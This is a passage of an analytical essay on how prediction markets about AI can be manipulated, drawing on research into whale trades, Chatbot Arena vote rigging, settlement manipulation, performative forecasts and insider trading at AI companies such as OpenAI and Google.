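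A whale with 30% of the money and a valuation 10 points too high thus makes the price 3 points too high. Smart and colleagues conclude that a whale needs about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, but the formula has no such threshold, and a manipulator can trade as if the contract were worth almost anything. A whale with 10% of the money who trades as though a 50% event were 90% likely moves the price by 4 points, as much as a whale with 40% of the money whose valuation is 10 points too high.

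Well-informed traders made more money in the simulations when a whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. In their theory, larger profits make prices more accurate by leading traders to do more research, but Smart and colleagues fixed each trader's expertise in advance, so traders couldn't respond this way. The simulated price recovered at nearly the normal speed when traders gave some weight to the market price in forming their opinions. When they relied on it completely, the price recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

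Every simulated trader received fresh evidence about the truth at each step, which is a generous assumption for many AI questions. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, simulated a market in which traders had only their own opinions and the price. With 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, about 40% of a 5-point push eventually disappeared. If each trader moved 80% of the way from their own belief to the market price, only 16% of the push disappeared, and if they adopted the price, all of it remained. A larger crowd of 61 traders with independent beliefs removed 82% of the push. Traders betting on the LiveBench coding ranking can look up the current ranking, but those betting on an AI catastrophe have little to go on except other people's opinions, including the price.

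Lastly, correcting a price has to pay better than other uses of the money. The trader who stakes 9.55 units to earn 0.50 expects a return of about 5%. That is excellent over a month, but over five years it comes to about 1% a year, less than a savings account might pay. The trader could sell early if others pushed the price back first, but those other traders face the same poor return. This is one reason markets on distant questions attract few traders.

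### Laboratory markets and old elections

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the theory in a laboratory market in 2006. They rewarded some participants for a high price, so those participants had a reason to offer more than the asset was worth. The other participants compensated by changing the prices at which they would accept a trade, and market prices were as accurate as without manipulators. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, added observers who saw only the prices and had to forecast the asset's value. Some traders gained if these forecasts moved in a certain direction. They tried to push the price, but it remained informative.

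Porter later co-authored a study that found the opposite. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), manipulators had plenty of money and no aim except to move the price. They could destroy the information in market prices and mislead people who relied on those prices for forecasts. The experiments are compatible if the outcome depends on how much money manipulators have relative to other traders, as it does in the simulations. An AI company betting in a small market about its own products would be more like the 2011 manipulators than the 2006 ones.

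Laboratory markets are small and artificial, and students trading on simple puzzles may behave differently from people who choose to bet on AI. Field tests avoid that problem. In a 1998 study, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Racing meets the theory's conditions unusually well, because bettors have seen many similar races and get paid the same afternoon. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election, and prices soon returned close to their previous levels. However, so few bets were unlikely to detect a small, lasting effect.

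Rhode and Strumpf also studied US election betting in the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look like winners. *When Predictions Become News* quotes a 1999 email in which a party's local headquarters in Berlin urged members to bet in an election market, pointing out that a large newspaper, the *Tagesspiegel*, published the prices every day. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, Mitt Romney's price on one betting site jumped from just under 41 cents to nearly 49, which suggested an almost tied race. It quickly fell back, and few journalists noticed. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi later examined an apparent attempt to manipulate that election's market, but nobody has publicly confirmed who caused the jump or why.

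Motive is just as hard to establish with larger sums. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump and temporarily pushed up Trump's price on Polymarket. Schwartz (2024) reports in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning* that the trades raised suspicions of manipulation, but Polymarket said the trader was experienced and had no bad intentions. Trump won, so anyone who had bet against the French trader to correct the price would have lost money.

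### Random trades on Manifold

In most historical cases, nobody knows what the price would have been without the suspicious trades. Rasooly and Rozzi solved this problem by randomizing their trades. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 Manifold markets and, in each one, either bought Yes until the price rose by 5 points, bought No until it fell by 5 points, or did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

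The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices, but it was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day figure is less certain than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 8 points. Because the gap combines 5-point pushes in opposite directions, a single push still distorted the price by a little under 3 points after 60 days.

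Some markets were harder to manipulate than others. For each feature they recorded, Rasooly and Rozzi compared the gap after a week in markets with more of that feature to the gap in markets with less. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature were unrelated to the gap.

| Feature of the market | Gap where present or above the median | Gap elsewhere | p-value |
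|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

All the differences are in the direction the theory suggests, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The researchers could not assign these features at random, so busy markets may have recovered faster for some other reason. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (an average of 56), 63% of the gap remained after a week.

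Users could convert Manifold's play money only into charitable donations, so they might have been less eager to correct prices than people who could keep their winnings. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this after Manifold introduced a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they moved prices up or down by 4 points in 110 markets that used the new currency. The gap between the markets moved up and those moved down fell from 8.0 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. Prices seem to have recovered faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was small and the markets tended to be more active. When they compared only markets with some trading in the previous day, the two experiments gave similar results.

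These results refute the view that traders quickly undo any manipulation. They conflict less with Hanson and Oprea's claim that the prospect of manipulation improves accuracy on average, because Rasooly and Rozzi did not measure accuracy. The sums were also small. In the main experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points. At the rates in the constant-product example, a trader who reversed a $2 push could expect to earn about ten cents, which is too little to justify researching the question. In the dollar markets, the average push cost $15.72 and the largest cost $175. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in a market where a trader could earn thousands of dollars by correcting the price.

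Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their results understate the danger, because they traded only once in each market. A determined manipulator could trade repeatedly, vary the amounts and post persuasive comments. Their model also predicts that a manipulated change of a given size lasts longer in a market with a lot of money in it, because reversing the change costs more and traders may take such an expensive bet as a sign of inside knowledge. This prediction seems to conflict with their finding that busier markets resisted manipulation better, and they could not test it on the largest markets.

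Artificial intelligence was the most common topic in the main experiment, with 103 of the 817 markets, but the paper gives no separate result for it. The researchers also excluded markets that would not resolve by the end of 2025, which leaves out most questions about AI risk. They thought that very long-running markets might be easier to manipulate. This is likely, because traders earn a low return by correcting prices in markets that resolve far in the future, but the experiment provides no evidence on it. Markets with a counterpart on Metaculus recovered faster, which is mildly encouraging because Metaculus has forecasts on many of the best-known AI questions. However, Manifold's traders don't simply copy those forecasts, since the two sites' dates for general AI are six years apart.

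### From a price to a news story

A manipulator who wants to influence the public usually needs journalists to report the price. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied when journalists do so in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*. They linked 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets. They used a language model to help find 1,582 sentences that quoted market odds, had two people check a sample of its labels, and matched 918 of the sentences to a specific market. In the trades, they found 44,976 sudden price moves of at least 5 points with unusually heavy buying or selling on one side.

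In the three days after such a move, journalists quoted the market's odds about a third more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks. The increase appeared in politics, sports, finance and cryptocurrency. In technology, the category most relevant to AI, the estimated change was positive in 2024, negative in 2025, and slightly negative over both years. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that reporters cover product announcements directly and have little need for betting odds.

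A market's prominence, measured by its earlier trading volume, was a much better predictor of whether journalists would quote it than the size of the move in its probability, which the researchers had expected to matter most. On a common scale, the coefficient for prominence was nearly four times that for the size of the move.

Moving a technology market is fairly cheap. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated how much net buying or selling usually accompanied a 5-point price change. The median was $8,144 in technology, compared with $20,750 in politics and $110,183 in sports. These figures cover only the 43% of contracts for which they detected a clear link between trading and price. The rest include both very deep markets and markets with hardly any trading, so $8,144 is a poor guide to the cost of moving any particular AI contract.

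The cost per cited move is the median cost of a 5-point move divided by the share of moves after which journalists quoted the market within a week. When markets were grouped by prominence, it was between roughly $0.7 million and $1.0 million in every group. The most prominent fifth of markets cost about 11 times as much to move as the least prominent fifth, but journalists quoted them about 12 times as often (6.93% of moves against 0.55%). The cost per cited move was $455,000 in politics and about $1.2 million in technology, because journalists quoted technology markets after only 0.68% of moves.

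Ibrahim and Zaki rightly warn against reading these figures as prices at which someone could buy a news story. The figures are based on every citation after a move, including those that would have appeared anyway. If the citation rate rises by a third, only about a quarter of the citations that follow a move are extra, which would make each extra citation cost roughly four times as much. On the other hand, a manipulator gets shares that can be sold later, so the true loss may be a small fraction of the amount traded. There is no good way to tell which of these opposing corrections is larger.

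The data also don't show that anyone manipulated a market. When an AI company releases an unexpectedly good model, informed traders buy the company's contract, the price jumps, and journalists writing about the release mention the odds. The data would look the same if a manipulator had bought the contract and journalists had taken the new price at face value. Ibrahim and Zaki compared each market with its own ordinary weeks and with similar markets whose prices had not jumped in the same week. These comparisons rule out that the markets were always in the news, but they can't rule out an event that affected both one market and its press coverage. In 74% of the cases with a recorded time, the first citation came after the price move, which would be expected under either explanation.

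These results may be out of date. News outlets began making deals with Kalshi and Polymarket only near the end of the period studied, and Fox made one with Kalshi in March 2026. Journalists who have odds built into their tools and broadcasts will probably quote them more often, which would reduce the cost of each cited move. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that news outlets treat odds as they would a poll, and report the site, the wording of the contract, the time, the recent trading volume and whether the price had just moved on unusually heavy trading. A reader who learned that $8,000 of buying had caused a 5-point rise in an AI market would probably give the rise less weight.

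### Fake trading volume

Trading volume is easy to fake. In wash trading, a person buys and sells the same contracts through accounts they control, so that a market looks busier than it is. The price need not change, and the trader loses little apart from fees.

The best available figures on wash trading are from the 2024 US presidential election. Schwartz reports that the blockchain research firm Chaos Labs estimated that about a third of the trading on Polymarket's presidential market was likely wash trading, and that the share was similar across the site. Inca Digital independently found that wash trading might explain a significant part of the presidential market's volume. Neither firm examined AI markets separately, and Polymarket has changed a good deal since.

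Most of this trading probably had nothing to do with forecasts. Cryptocurrency businesses sometimes give free tokens to their most active users, and traders may have hoped that Polymarket would do the same. Polymarket's accounting also exaggerated the volume. Polymarket reported $2.7 billion in bets on the presidential market, while Inca estimated the total at about $1.75 billion. According to Chaos Labs, Polymarket counted each share as a dollar even if the buyer had paid one cent for it.

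Fake volume makes a manipulated price more convincing. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, markets with more recent trading recovered faster, presumably because more people were paying attention. Wash trading, in which a trader trades with their own second account, adds volume without adding attention, so a market with many wash trades could look well protected but be easy to move. Wash trading might also help a price get into the news. Journalists were most likely to quote markets with a large trading volume, and Ibrahim and Zaki's measure of prominence would include wash trades.

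## Changing the event or the source that decides the question

A trader who pushes up a price loses money if the event doesn't happen. Someone who can bring about the event, or change what the deciding source reports, avoids that loss. This is called outcome manipulation, and accurate prices don't prevent it. Suppose a contract that pays out if a company's AI model ranks first is trading at 10 cents. A trader buys 20,000 contracts for $2,000 and then arranges for the model to rank first. By the last day the price has risen to 99 cents. Traders who bet against the rise lose money, and a researcher who later checks the market's record finds an excellent forecast, even though the price was right because the trader had fixed the result.

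Let N be the number of contracts the manipulator holds, each paying $1. If interference raises the chance of winning from p to q and costs C, it pays when

N × (q − p) > C.

If the trader in the example could raise the chance from 10% to 40%, the interference would be worth $6,000, before subtracting expenses and allowing for the risk of punishment. Other traders can spoil the plan by anticipating it and raising the price before the manipulator buys. Once somebody holds the contracts, though, the price they paid doesn't affect whether interfering is worthwhile. A company can also gain from the result itself, and for a large AI company the publicity from ranking first is probably worth far more than any bet.

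### Markets that settle on a chatbot leaderboard

LMArena, now called Arena, runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, on which the "best AI model" markets settle. Visitors vote between two answers without seeing which models wrote them. LMArena converts the votes into scores on a scale where a model that is d points ahead of another should win a fraction

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the votes between them. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points to 51.6%. Eleven points was the gap between the top two models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, on 24 November 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026).

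According to Polymarket Explorer, Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026 pays on the company whose model ranks first at noon Eastern time on 31 December. It uses the text leaderboard with "style control" switched off, so the rankings are not corrected for features such as the length of answers. Kalshi pays on a named model and checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m., so a change of leader in the two hours between the checks could affect Polymarket's result but not Kalshi's. Forecasting platforms have also relied on this leaderboard. Good Judgment Open resolved *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) using the rankings on a single afternoon in November 2025.

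Arena publishes a margin of error for each score and shows models as tied when the margins imply it. Kalshi awards a tie to the higher score, so a contract can pay out on a difference too small to separate the models statistically. The money involved is considerable. DeFi Rate puts trading in Polymarket's monthly market at $36.3 million in December 2025, although it had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026.

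### How few votes could change the ranking

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could alter Chatbot Arena's ranking if the site had no bot protection or other defences. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds could be enough, and in one demonstration raised a small model by 15 places. Both teams used offline simulations, not the live site.

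A market on first place may be harder to rig than these figures suggest. Min and colleagues point out that the thousand votes exclude comparisons in which the favoured model doesn't appear. Counting those, they say, the approach that Huang's team studied needs more than 20,000 votes to lift a high-ranked model by one place. The trader who stood to gain $6,000 could spend up to $6 per vote if a thousand votes were enough, but only 30 cents per vote if it took 20,000.

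Min's team warned LMArena in September 2024. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers, who already had bot protection, rate limits on voting and a system for detecting malicious users. The developers were also adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Huang's team expected the defences to make an attack substantially more expensive.

In March 2025 a pseudonymous Reddit user claimed to have rigged votes on the leaderboard and won bets on the result. Readers of the post put the profit at between $10,000 and $15,000. LMArena denied that such an attack would work, saying that it filters out suspicious votes and that an attacker might not notice the filtering. It did not say that it had found and discarded this user's votes. The post has since disappeared, and the claim remains unproven.

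### Private testing by large companies

A company can raise its leaderboard score without false votes by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could do this, after analysing two million votes and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The Decoder reported that Meta tested 27 versions, Google 10 and Amazon 7 between January and March 2025.

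Picking the best of several scores exaggerates quality even if the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. If the luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten identical versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting identical models, and two of the scores were 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference is within the margins of error, but a company that can keep the higher score still benefits from that error.

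The two sides disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh's team calculated that testing ten versions could add around 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. Even on that estimate, a model released shortly before a market's deadline could win through selection alone, since only 11 points separated Carbon from Argon.

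LMArena also denies favouring anyone. It says that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025. Cohere sells models, and its research laboratory led the study. Willison quotes the researchers' disclosure that they began the work after one of their models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. That gives them an interest in the result, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic of picking the best score. LMArena did promise that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after the release.

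Companies can also train a model to please voters. In spring 2025 Meta entered LMArena's leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). The ordinary version did significantly worse, according to The Decoder. Meta presumably wanted publicity and was not trying to win a bet. But a trader who judged Llama 4 by the version that people could download would have misjudged its place on the leaderboard, which determines how the contracts pay out.

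### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

The most detailed evidence of traders changing an outcome to win a bet concerns Bitcoin, not AI. Polymarket's five-minute contract pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. A holder can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price up to that level. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looked for this by comparing trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract's launch on 12 February 2026.

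After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. The rise was nearly four times as large in windows where the contract was priced near 50 cents, when a small push could decide the outcome. In those windows, about a quarter of the last-second price move reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that much of the trading was not a response to news.

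Dai and colleagues classed a window as manipulated if its late trading, relative to the rest of the window, was among the most lopsided 10%. About 1,600 windows in two months met this criterion. In normal windows, when the market gave a side at most a 10% chance ten seconds before the end, that side won 1% of the time. In windows classed as manipulated, such a side won 34% of the time when the late trading pushed in its favour. Real news could explain some of this difference, since it would cause both a burst of trading and an upset.

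They estimate that 821 accounts gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, mostly from ordinary traders, who lost $7.6 million. They identified these accounts by their profits in the same windows and did not observe who had bought Bitcoin, so the group probably includes some traders who were just lucky. The accounts roughly broke even in normal windows.

In a fifteen-minute contract with the same settlement rule, the late imbalance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on Bitcoin's price. Over fifteen minutes the price has more time to move away from its starting point, so fewer windows end close enough to that point for a push to change the outcome.

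Polymarket made a second test possible by changing how it settled the five-minute contract. From 14 August 2026, it used the average price over the last 60 seconds instead of the price at a single instant. A push during the final ten seconds then moves the deciding price by only a sixth as much as before.

| | 79 days before the change | 79 days from 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in late imbalance, compared with before any such contracts | 30% | 13% |
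| Success of pushes against a side with at least a 90% chance | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Profit in manipulated windows of 921 accounts chosen for their earlier gains | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

Their profits would have fallen somewhat anyway, because any group chosen for past winnings includes lucky people. Luck can't explain why the late trading also shrank, which makes the case for manipulation much stronger.

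### Better ways to settle AI questions

The "best AI model" contracts have the same weakness as the old Bitcoin rule because they depend on one reading of one source at a publicly known time. Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract is even more vulnerable because it pays out for a single day in first place, and a manipulator can choose which day.

Averaging the leaderboard over December would probably help less than averaging helped with Bitcoin. The effect of a burst of Bitcoin buying partly wears off within seconds, whereas false votes stay in a model's score until LMArena finds and removes them. An average would still defeat a burst of false votes on the last day, and it would give LMArena time to investigate. A longer wait before settlement helps only if the leading models' scores move apart in the meantime, which may not happen.

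The contract could also divide the payout when the leaders' margins of error overlap. Under the present rules, a single point can decide whether a contract pays nothing or $1, so a small change to a score can be worth a lot. Dividing the payout would reduce that difference, although traders might find the contract less exciting.

A question can also rely on several sources. Kalshi's *LLMCHESS* contract lists sixteen news organisations as sources, from the Associated Press to The Information. Misleading sixteen organisations should be harder than rigging one vote, unless they all repeat the same company's press release.

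### Events that a company controls

Some AI questions need no rigging because one company decides the answer. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* contract pays if a named company releases a named model to the public before a stated date, and the company is also the source that settles the question. Moving a launch by two days may cost very little. Kalshi sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per trader on each such contract, the level at which exchanges usually start asking a trader questions. For a trader who would collect $25,000, turning an even chance into a certainty is worth $12,500. That sum is trivial to an AI company but might tempt an engineer or manager who can delay a launch. Staff who know the launch date could also profit without changing it.

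A contract on whether a company will declare that it has reached AGI would be even easier to influence, since the company can make the declaration whenever it likes. The price would reflect how much the company wanted to make the announcement as well as what its systems could do. Metaculus' question on general AI avoids this by requiring a system to pass a set of tests. But somebody has to run the two-hour conversation test, and a company could delay the question's resolution by not entering its system.

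Unclear wording gives people another way to influence a result, by arguing over what the question means. Under the *MODELRELEASE* rules, a release to only some paying members counts, but a closed beta (a trial for invited users) does not. A model that a few hundred invited companies pay to use would seem to fit both descriptions. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a similar dispute outside AI, in which traders had millions of dollars at stake on whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at the Super Bowl. Kalshi's rules for AI contracts let it review an outcome at its sole discretion before paying. This could protect traders from a rigged leaderboard, but it also means they have to predict the exchange's judgement.

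A set of contracts that leaves out a possible winner, like the set on LiveBench, can also pay nothing at all. This happened in July 2026 to Kalshi's contracts on the top model, after people had traded $1.7 million of them.

### The US rule on contracts open to manipulation

US law allows registered exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", a requirement called Core Principle 3. In March 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates these exchanges, issued an advisory on how the requirement applies to event contracts. The advisory covers all event contracts, not just those on sport, according to Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026). It singles out contracts that settle on the action of one person or a small group, such as a referee, according to Mondaq's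 *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. A contract on a declaration of AGI seems to fit that description, and one on a model's release date probably does too.

Exchanges largely apply the principle to themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that they can list a contract by certifying that it complies, and that they give the agency an analysis of how well it resists manipulation. The public may never see that analysis. Kalshi's *OAIGOOGLE* (2024) filing, for a contract on the gap between OpenAI's and Google's best Chatbot Arena scores, put the discussion of the core principles in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't tell whether Kalshi considered vote rigging or what it concluded.

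Regulators have not yet settled which kinds of trading count as manipulative, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026 that addresses whether event contracts on certain listed activities are in the public interest, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule does not replace Core Principle 3.

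### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster can also change an outcome just by publishing a forecast. Suppose a well-known forecaster gives a probability g that hackers using AI will cause a large power cut this year. The chance would be 20% if nobody expected an attack, but every ten points in the forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by five points. The chance after publication is then 0.2 − 0.5g, so only a forecast of 13.3% matches the chance after people react to it. Researchers call such a forecast a fixed point.

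Under the Brier score, the forecaster does better by publishing 22.5% than by publishing the fixed point. The higher forecast frightens people into cutting the chance to 8.75%. Although the forecast is then too high, the outcome is much easier to predict, and the expected score improves from 0.116 to 0.099. The opposite can happen when a forecast makes its event more likely. For example, an optimistic forecast of a new capability might attract investment that helps bring it about.

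| Chance after publication | Fixed point | Report with the best expected Brier score | Chance after that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 − 0.5g (a warning prompts precautions) | 13.3% | 22.5% | 8.75% |
| 0.2 + 0.2g (optimism attracts investment) | 25% | 16.7% | 23.3% |

In both cases the forecaster gains by steering the event away from a 50% chance, where the expected Brier score is worst. The gap between the reported probability and the event's resulting probability equals the report's distance from 50% multiplied by the strength of the influence, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A single Metaculus user has almost no influence on the event, but a forecast that governments act on could have much more.

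Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied the general problem in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*. They proved that the best-scoring report usually differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is out. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close as the designer likes to a fixed point, meaning a report that matches what the forecaster believes once it is out. They also proved that no rule can do this for questions with more than two possible answers, which would include which company will have the leading model.

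A score may even reward a forecaster for causing harm. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score, p(1 − p), is best when the event is either impossible or certain. Someone who thinks an attack is 60% likely could improve that score by helping the attackers. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, worked out which proper scoring rules avoid this. One that does so gives each forecaster a bonus of one full Brier point if the attack doesn't happen. The expected reward is then

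(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)²,

which always falls as the attack becomes more likely. Honest reporting remains the best policy, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast.

Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, payments that never reward harm cost an organiser with n forecasters on the order of n times as much as ordinary payments. Every forecaster who might do harm needs a separate bonus, while an ordinary scheme can split one reward among them. A prediction market can't pay such a bonus out of its traders' stakes, because for every trader who gains if the attack doesn't happen, another gains if it does.

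## Trading on inside knowledge at AI companies

Many people at an AI company know the date of a launch in advance, though few can change it. An employee who bets on that date is engaging in insider trading, which means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. Insider trading usually makes a price more accurate, unlike manipulation. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a model is released by Friday trades at 20 cents, and an engineer knows that the company has fixed the launch for Thursday. The engineer's purchases push the price towards its correct value of $1. A manipulator who made the same purchases when no launch was coming would push the price further from its correct value.

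Insiders don't correct a price completely, because they gain from keeping their information secret while they are still buying. In Kyle's model, the informed trader limits the size of their orders so that the dealer can't fully infer the information from them, and one round of trading removes only half of the dealer's uncertainty, measured as variance.

### When an insider's bet misleads

An insider can also profit by first pushing the price the wrong way. Suppose Yes on the Friday release costs 30 cents, and the engineer knows that the launch has slipped and the true chance is 5%. The engineer buys 1,000 Yes contracts at an average of 40 cents. Other traders take this as a sign of good news from inside the company and buy too, until Yes costs 65 cents. The engineer then buys 5,000 No contracts at 35 cents each instead of the original 70, which saves $1,750. The expected loss on the Yes contracts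 is $350.

In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) say that buying to mislead other traders is self-defeating unless those traders stay fooled for long enough. An insider who tries this risks less than an ordinary manipulator, who may not know how the question will resolve, but the attempt still fails if other traders don't follow.

The closest documented case involved misleading statements rather than misleading trades. In February 2026, former congressman George Santos traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while posting misleading messages about his plans. In July, the CFTC ordered him to give up $17,569.98 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years.

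People with no inside knowledge can exploit other traders' suspicions. Suppose traders think there is a probability a that a large buyer is an insider who knows the event will happen, and that any other buyer knows nothing. The price should then move to

a + (1 − a) × old price.

A price of 20% should rise to 60% if a, the probability that the trader is an insider who knows the event will happen, is 50%, and to 28% if a is 10%. A bluffer who passes for an insider causes the same rise, and on Polymarket a new account and a big bet may be enough to pass for one. The more often real insiders trade on AI launches, the further a bluff can move the price.

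### The OpenAI trades

In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about the firing earlier that year. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report at length. It was the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such bets.

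The same report included an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records every trade on a public ledger under an account address, called a wallet, rather than the owner's name. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000, and never bet from that wallet again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, a total of $309,486 was bet on the right outcome from 13 wallets with no trading history.

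The browser bets are suspicious, and Macey and Enriques note that a separate tool from Polysights also identified suspicious trades on that launch. But the 13 wallets could belong to one person or to thirteen, and a rumour might also attract new bettors. A better test would count the new wallets that bet on the wrong outcome in the same 40 hours. Unusual Whales chose its 77 positions using signs such as account age, trading history and bet size, none of which shows where the account's owner got the information. No one has publicly connected the dismissed employee to a flagged wallet.

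A much larger study suggests that flagging a trade as suspicious proves little. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir screened Polymarket trades on all subjects from February 2024 to February 2026 and flagged 210,718 suspicious wallet-market pairs. Macey and Enriques report that in the 197,705 pairs that had resolved, the wallets were on the winning side 75.03% of the time, compared with the 74.35% implied by the prices paid, a difference of only about 1,350 wins. The most suspicious groups did much better, earning $171.8 million more than their prices implied, but the less suspicious groups earned $52.8 million less. Mitts and Ofir say that even the best results may come from skill, conviction or lawful research.

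Another team, led by Roberto Gómez-Cram, used a stricter screen that looked for implausibly good records, suspicious timing and a willingness to pay any price. It flagged 967 of about 1.72 million Polymarket accounts as likely insiders, and those accounts made up about 0.2% of trading volume. Because this screen depends partly on an account's record, it may miss a person who knows one thing and bets once, as the owner of the Altman wallet did. The true amount of insider trading on AI events could therefore be well above or below the flagged amount.

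### The charges against a Google engineer

The largest known case at a company that makes AI models concerned bets on Google's search rankings, not AI forecasts. On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that Spagnuolo used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" to see the company's "Year in Search" rankings before publication. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), an account called AlphaRaccoon then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. One of its winning bets was that the singer D4vd would be the year's most-searched person.

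The CFTC filed a civil case on the same day. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the criminal charges, without flatly denying that Spagnuolo had used Google's information. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) gives their arguments:

- The bets were not swaps, a class of financial contract that the CFTC regulates, but ordinary gambling.
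- US law does not apply to a foreigner betting on a foreign site. Polymarket has its headquarters in New York, but a company based in Panama formally runs the site that Spagnuolo used.
- The rankings had no commercial value to Google.

The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion yet. The first argument gained some support in November, when a federal judge in Manhattan held that another company's sports contracts are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). That ruling doesn't bind the judge in Spagnuolo's case, and other courts have disagreed about sports contracts.

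The third argument draws on a 2025 appeal decision, *United States v. Chastain*. An executive had bought digital assets after learning that the employer would feature them on its website. The court threw out the wire fraud conviction, holding that confidential business information counts as property under the federal fraud laws only if it has commercial value to the company. A list of popular searches may fail that test, but the launch date of a major AI model would probably pass, since rivals could use it to plan their own releases. The argument about foreign betting matters more for AI companies, because if it succeeds, US authorities may be unable to act against the companies' employees abroad who bet on Polymarket's main site.

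### Would insiders make AI markets more accurate?

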